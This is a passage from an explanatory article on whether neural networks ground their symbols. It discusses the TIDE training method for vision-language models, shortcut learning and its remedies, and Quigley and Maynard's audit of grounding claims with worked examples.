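The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the image reveals about the answer once we know the question. Suppose the correct number of legs is four in 99 per cent of questions and three in the rest, and the image always shows which. The best model that ignores the images then has an average penalty of only 0.056, compared with 0 for a model that counts perfectly. Training therefore does little to encourage the model to use the images. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training does not determine how a model should respond to one.

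The researchers' method, called TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the connection between the image encoder and the language model to match each question with its own image. The second trains the language model on 3,000 questions, each with four images: the correct one, a black one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. The model should answer when the image is correct and decline otherwise.

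Ahmed and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 new questions from ten fields, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. They trained ten models in 15 training runs. Before training, the models gave unsupported answers to between 45.0% and 88.2% of the questions with black or wrong images, compared with between 2.9% and 18.1% afterwards. A language model judged the responses using captions of the images, and a comparison with human labels suggests that the model judge overestimated the rates.

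The improvement depended on the kind of wrong image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, the rate fell from 0.739 to 0.004 with black images and from 0.237 to 0.035 with images from another field. With wrong images from the same field, it fell only from 0.375 to 0.244. This last case is the most relevant to grounding, because a model has to use details of an X-ray to notice that it belongs to another patient. To reject a photograph of a street, it only has to recognise that the photograph isn't an X-ray.

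The trained models also refused more questions about the correct image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate of these false refusals rose from 0.026 to an average of 0.148, and ranged from 0.035 to 0.250 across runs that differed only in their random starting point. In the run with the lowest rate of unsupported answers, 0.029, a different model, InternVL3-8B, refused 0.443 of the questions it should have answered, and its accuracy fell from 0.529 to 0.359. A model that refused everything would never give an unsupported answer, so readers need to consider the rate of unsupported answers together with the rate of false refusals.

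In further experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training the language model only on correct images and answers raised its rate of unsupported answers from 0.447 to 0.964. When the training also included refusals to unanswerable questions, but no wrong images, the rate was 0.773. With all four kinds of image, it was 0.061. Training on refusals was therefore not enough without examples in which the image determined whether the model should refuse.

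This doesn't mean that the model became better at seeing, because its accuracy on HallusionBench, a separate test of whether models depend on images, rose only from 0.562 to 0.567 after training. On this model, a separate program that blocked mismatched images removed about as many unsupported answers, though it lost more correct ones. TIDE mainly excludes answers that a model would give whatever the image showed. A picture of a five-legged puma matches a question about the puma's legs, so a model could pass this test and still answer "four" from memory.

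### Separating a feature from its proxies

To find out whether the cow network tracks cows or green ground, we could test it on 250 photographs each of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. A network that tracks cows will label all 1,000 correctly, but one that tracks green ground will get only 500 right, which is no better than guessing.

This test rules out green ground as the basis for the labels, but not proxies that nobody thought to vary. If all the cows have ear tags and none of the camels do, a network that tracks ear tags will also score 100 per cent. Still, each time a test separates another feature from cows, fewer possible proxies remain. A feature that is present with cows on beaches, in sheds and in snow, with and without ear tags, is probably part of the animal, though it may be only a texture in its hide.

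### New tasks and new combinations

A reuse test can expose the driving network's swapped concepts, which no new image can do. The test keeps the network fixed and uses its values in a new rule, such as the ambulance's. Of the 27 maps that drive the ordinary car correctly, only 4 always give the right "pedestrian" value, so a rule that depends only on that value exposes the other 23. A second rule that depends only on the "red light" value, such as one for recording red lights, would expose three of the remaining four, leaving only the intended map. But to mark these tests, we have to know whether each scene contains a pedestrian and whether it contains a red light, so we would in effect be labelling the concepts.

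Other combinations of tasks can leave more shortcuts than they seem to. Marconato and colleagues consider a network that reads handwritten digits and is trained only on the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2. They say that requiring both the correct sum and the correct product leaves only the intended reading. But a network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20, and it can swap 3 and 2 in the same way, so four readings remain. Asking which digit in each pair is larger would exclude the three unintended ones, because swapping the digits changes the answer.

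Researchers can also leave some combinations of concepts out of training and use them as a test. This can expose a network that has learned each familiar scene as a separate case. In the driving example, if training leaves out scenes with both a pedestrian and a red light, 36 maps are possible. Testing on those scenes exposes the 9 that would drive on. The swapped map passes because it labels these scenes "both" and stops. Withholding combinations can therefore rule out some memorisation, but not a consistent misreading of the concepts.

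### Labelling the concepts directly

The most direct remedy is to give the network labels for its concepts as well as for its final answers, but labelling only some situations may leave gaps. Suppose people label the concepts for an empty road, a lone red light and a lone pedestrian. The driving network can still classify a scene with both a red light and a pedestrian as only a red light, only a pedestrian, or both, because the car stops in each case. A flexible network may need labels for every combination of concepts, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no concept.

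A method based on prototypes needs fewer labels. People label a few examples of each concept, and the network averages its internal states for those examples. It then classifies a new image by how close its state is to each average. Marconato and colleagues report that this can exclude as many shortcuts as full concept labels if the concepts form separate clusters in the network's states. However, if the cows in the examples all stand on grass, the average may represent grass as much as cows.

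Marconato and colleagues compare these and other remedies in their overview. In the table, "yes" means a remedy prevented all shortcuts in the experiments they reviewed, "no" means it did not, and a dash means it had not been tested. The visual logic tasks use patterns of shapes and computer-generated scenes.

| Remedy | Digit arithmetic | Visual logic | Real driving scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
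| Labels for the concepts | yes | yes | no |
| Prototypes | yes | yes | no |
| A second task | yes | – | – |
| Redrawing the image from the concepts | yes | – | – |
| Concept labels inferred from the rule | yes | – | no |
| Encouraging varied concept predictions | – | – | no |

None of the four remedies tested on real driving scenes removed all the shortcuts. This failure may have more than one cause, since the concepts are harder to recognise in a street scene than in a picture of a single digit.

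When concept labels are unavailable, researchers can train several networks on the same task and compare their concepts. If the task allows no shortcuts, all networks that fit it perfectly must agree. Disagreement among such networks is therefore evidence of shortcuts, but agreement does not rule them out, because all the networks may have learned the same one.

### An audit of grounding claims

No single test covers all these cases, and behavioural tests alone cannot show which internal mechanism produced an answer. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, propose combining behavioural and internal evidence in one audit. The auditor first specifies what each symbol should mean and how to measure the distance between two meanings. The audit then produces a profile with several measures instead of a single score.

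- Authenticity records whether the mechanisms that connect symbols to meanings belong to the system, and whether it acquired them through its own learning or evolution. If an auditor trains a probe to read meanings from the system's states, the probe counts as the auditor's instrument.
- Preservation measures how far the system's interpretation of each single symbol is from the declared meaning.
- Correlational faithfulness does the same for combinations of symbols.
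- Etiological faithfulness asks whether a chosen mechanism contributes to success now, and whether training or another selection process kept it for that contribution.
- Robustness measures how much the system's interpretation changes when someone disturbs the input or the internal states.
- Compositionality compares the interpretation of a combination with what the system's own interpretations of its parts would give, and also counts how many withheld combinations succeed.

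For the present contribution of a mechanism M, Quigley and Maynard use its average causal effect on success:

ACE(M) = E_{P^do} [ Pr(succ | do(M = on)) − Pr(succ | do(M = off)) ]

Here "succ" means success at the task, and "do" means that the auditor sets the mechanism on or off instead of only observing it. Pr is probability, and E is the average over the test inputs. P^do means that the auditor has varied any declared incidental cues independently of the features that matter for success.

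We can apply the formula to the cow network's unit for green ground. On the original photographs, the network is always right with the unit on. With the unit off, it always outputs "camel", so it is right half the time, and the unit's causal effect is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On the 1,000 photographs that separate animals from ground, the network is right half the time whether the unit is on or off, so the effect is 0. For a unit that tracked cows, the effect would be 0.5 on both sets. Switching the unit off therefore distinguishes a unit that tracks green ground from one that tracks cows only if someone has first collected photographs that separate the two.

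### The command RED WEST

Quigley and Maynard demonstrate the audit on a small network that receives commands such as RED NORTH and outputs a point on a plane. RED stands for a landmark at (8, 8), BLUE stands for one at (2, 2), and each direction means a move of one unit, so the correct point for RED NORTH is (8, 9). The network learned by trial and error, with a reward for getting close and a bonus for landing within 0.5 units of the target. It trained on the six single words and all eight two-word commands except BLUE EAST and RED WEST.

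The network interpreted each individual word with an error below 0.1 and succeeded on seven of the eight commands, including BLUE EAST. It failed on RED WEST, whose correct point is (7, 8). The table shows what happened.

| | Point | Distance from (7, 8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network's reading of RED | (8.034, 7.955) | |
| Network's reading of WEST | (−1.077, −0.062) | |
| Sum of the two readings | (6.957, 7.893) | 0.115 |
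| Network's output for RED WEST | (7.518, 8.260) | 0.580 |

If the network had added its own readings of the two words, the result would have been well within the 0.5 limit, so a poor reading of either word did not cause the failure. The network might have memorised the familiar commands instead of learning to add, but Quigley and Maynard treat this only as a hypothesis.

The result depends on the chosen limit. With a limit of 0.6, all eight commands would succeed, and with a limit of 0.1, both withheld commands would fail. A second network, which learned from the correct coordinates, landed within 0.5 units on both withheld commands, so it passed the test of new combinations when judged only by success. But it followed the addition rule much less closely on those commands. Its outputs were 0.458 and 0.334 units from the sums of its own readings, compared with at most 0.057 on familiar commands.

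Quigley and Maynard tested the mechanism that handles directions by stopping the first network from processing anything after the first word. All seven commands that had succeeded then failed, so the causal effect was 7/8 = 0.875. This shows little more than that the network needs the second word. A network that goes to the landmark and ignores the direction will be about one unit from the target, which is outside the limit. The intervention also disrupts other processing, so it doesn't isolate a state that represents west.

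### Why training kept the mechanism

Quigley and Maynard leave the historical part of this measure "uncertified". The direction mechanism contributes to success now, but that doesn't show that training kept it for this reason. They suggest, but have not tried, retraining the network with a reward that depends only on the landmark. If the mechanism did not develop, that would be evidence that rewards for following directions had mattered. A further experiment, which they also have not run, would have to separate the effect of the success bonus from that of the reward for getting close.

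Selection-based theories of content require this kind of history. Someone who accepts such a theory could use the audit to find out whether a state has the right history, though the audit does not assume that history determines meaning. The question could stay open for a long time, because companies may not release the training records and retraining a large model is expensive.

Even a mechanism's present contribution depends on how the auditor disables it. In another demonstration, Quigley and Maynard compared word2vec, an older model that represents each word as a list of numbers, with people's ratings of how closely words are related. The model ordered pairs of words as people did in 0.787 of comparisons. Shuffling which word went with which list reduced this to 0.495, an effect of 0.292. Removing the ten main directions of variation in the lists reduced it only to 0.743, an effect of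 0.044. Their threshold was 0.10, so only the first intervention passed.

### What a good profile can show

The auditor's choice of standard limits what the audit can find. If an auditor of the self-driving car declares meanings only for "stop" and "go", the car with merged concepts will pass. Declaring meanings for "pedestrian" and "red light" would expose the merger, but the auditor has to decide in advance that these concepts matter. Quigley and Maynard also say that auditors should set limits on acceptable errors before seeing the results, and justify those limits by the consequences of a mistake. They set no such limits for most measures in the direction network's audit, so the audit describes the network but gives no overall verdict.

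Tests on a sample of inputs or disturbances can also miss the worst case. When Quigley and Maynard changed the direction network's internal state by a fixed amount in 256 random directions, its output moved by an average of 0.095 units. They calculated that a change of the same size in the worst direction would move the output by 0.840, enough to turn a success into a failure. They could calculate this exactly because the last step of the network was linear. For a large model, we would usually have only the results from the sample.

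Even a favourable profile would be evidence about meaning only when combined with a theory of content. On Millikan's theory, it matters why training kept the mechanism, whereas on Fodor's this history is irrelevant. Harnad would ask whether the system could recognise and handle the things its words refer to. The audit can provide evidence on these questions, but it does not show which of them matters for meaning.

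### Two ways of learning about the world

Quigley and Maynard propose an experiment to test whether interaction with the world makes a difference that measuring accuracy alone would not reveal. One system would learn contrastively, by matching images with captions as CLIP did, and the other would learn by acting and receiving feedback. The researchers would choose systems about equally accurate at interpreting images and text, then give both the same task in the world, such as fetching an object.

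Suppose mugs in captioned photographs usually stand beside coffee pots. A system could learn to treat a coffee pot as a sign of a mug. The researchers would measure the causal effect of the relevant mechanism in each system, first with the usual scenes and then with scenes in which coffee pots and mugs appeared independently. If A is this effect, the drop for each system is

D = A(P) − A(P^do)

where P stands for the usual scenes and P^do for the separated ones. On the two sets of cow photographs, the drop would be 0.5 for the unit that tracks green ground and 0 for one that tracks cows.

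With I for the interactive system and C for the contrastive one, Quigley and Maynard make two predictions:

A_I(P^do) − A_C(P^do) ≥ Δ_effect  and  D_C − D_I ≥ Δ_drop

The first is that the interactive system's mechanism will contribute more to success once the misleading cues are separated. The second is that its contribution will drop less. The researchers would set both positive margins, Δ_effect and Δ_drop, before the test.

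Either prediction could fail. A robot trained in a single kitchen might rely on the coffee pot more than a model trained on millions of captions, because acting on things does not by itself teach a system to distinguish them from their surroundings. If the interactive system did better, the researchers would still need to retrain it with rewards that no longer depended on success in the world. If the mechanism then failed to develop, that would suggest success had helped produce it. If it developed anyway, the result would be inconclusive, because something else in the training might have been enough.
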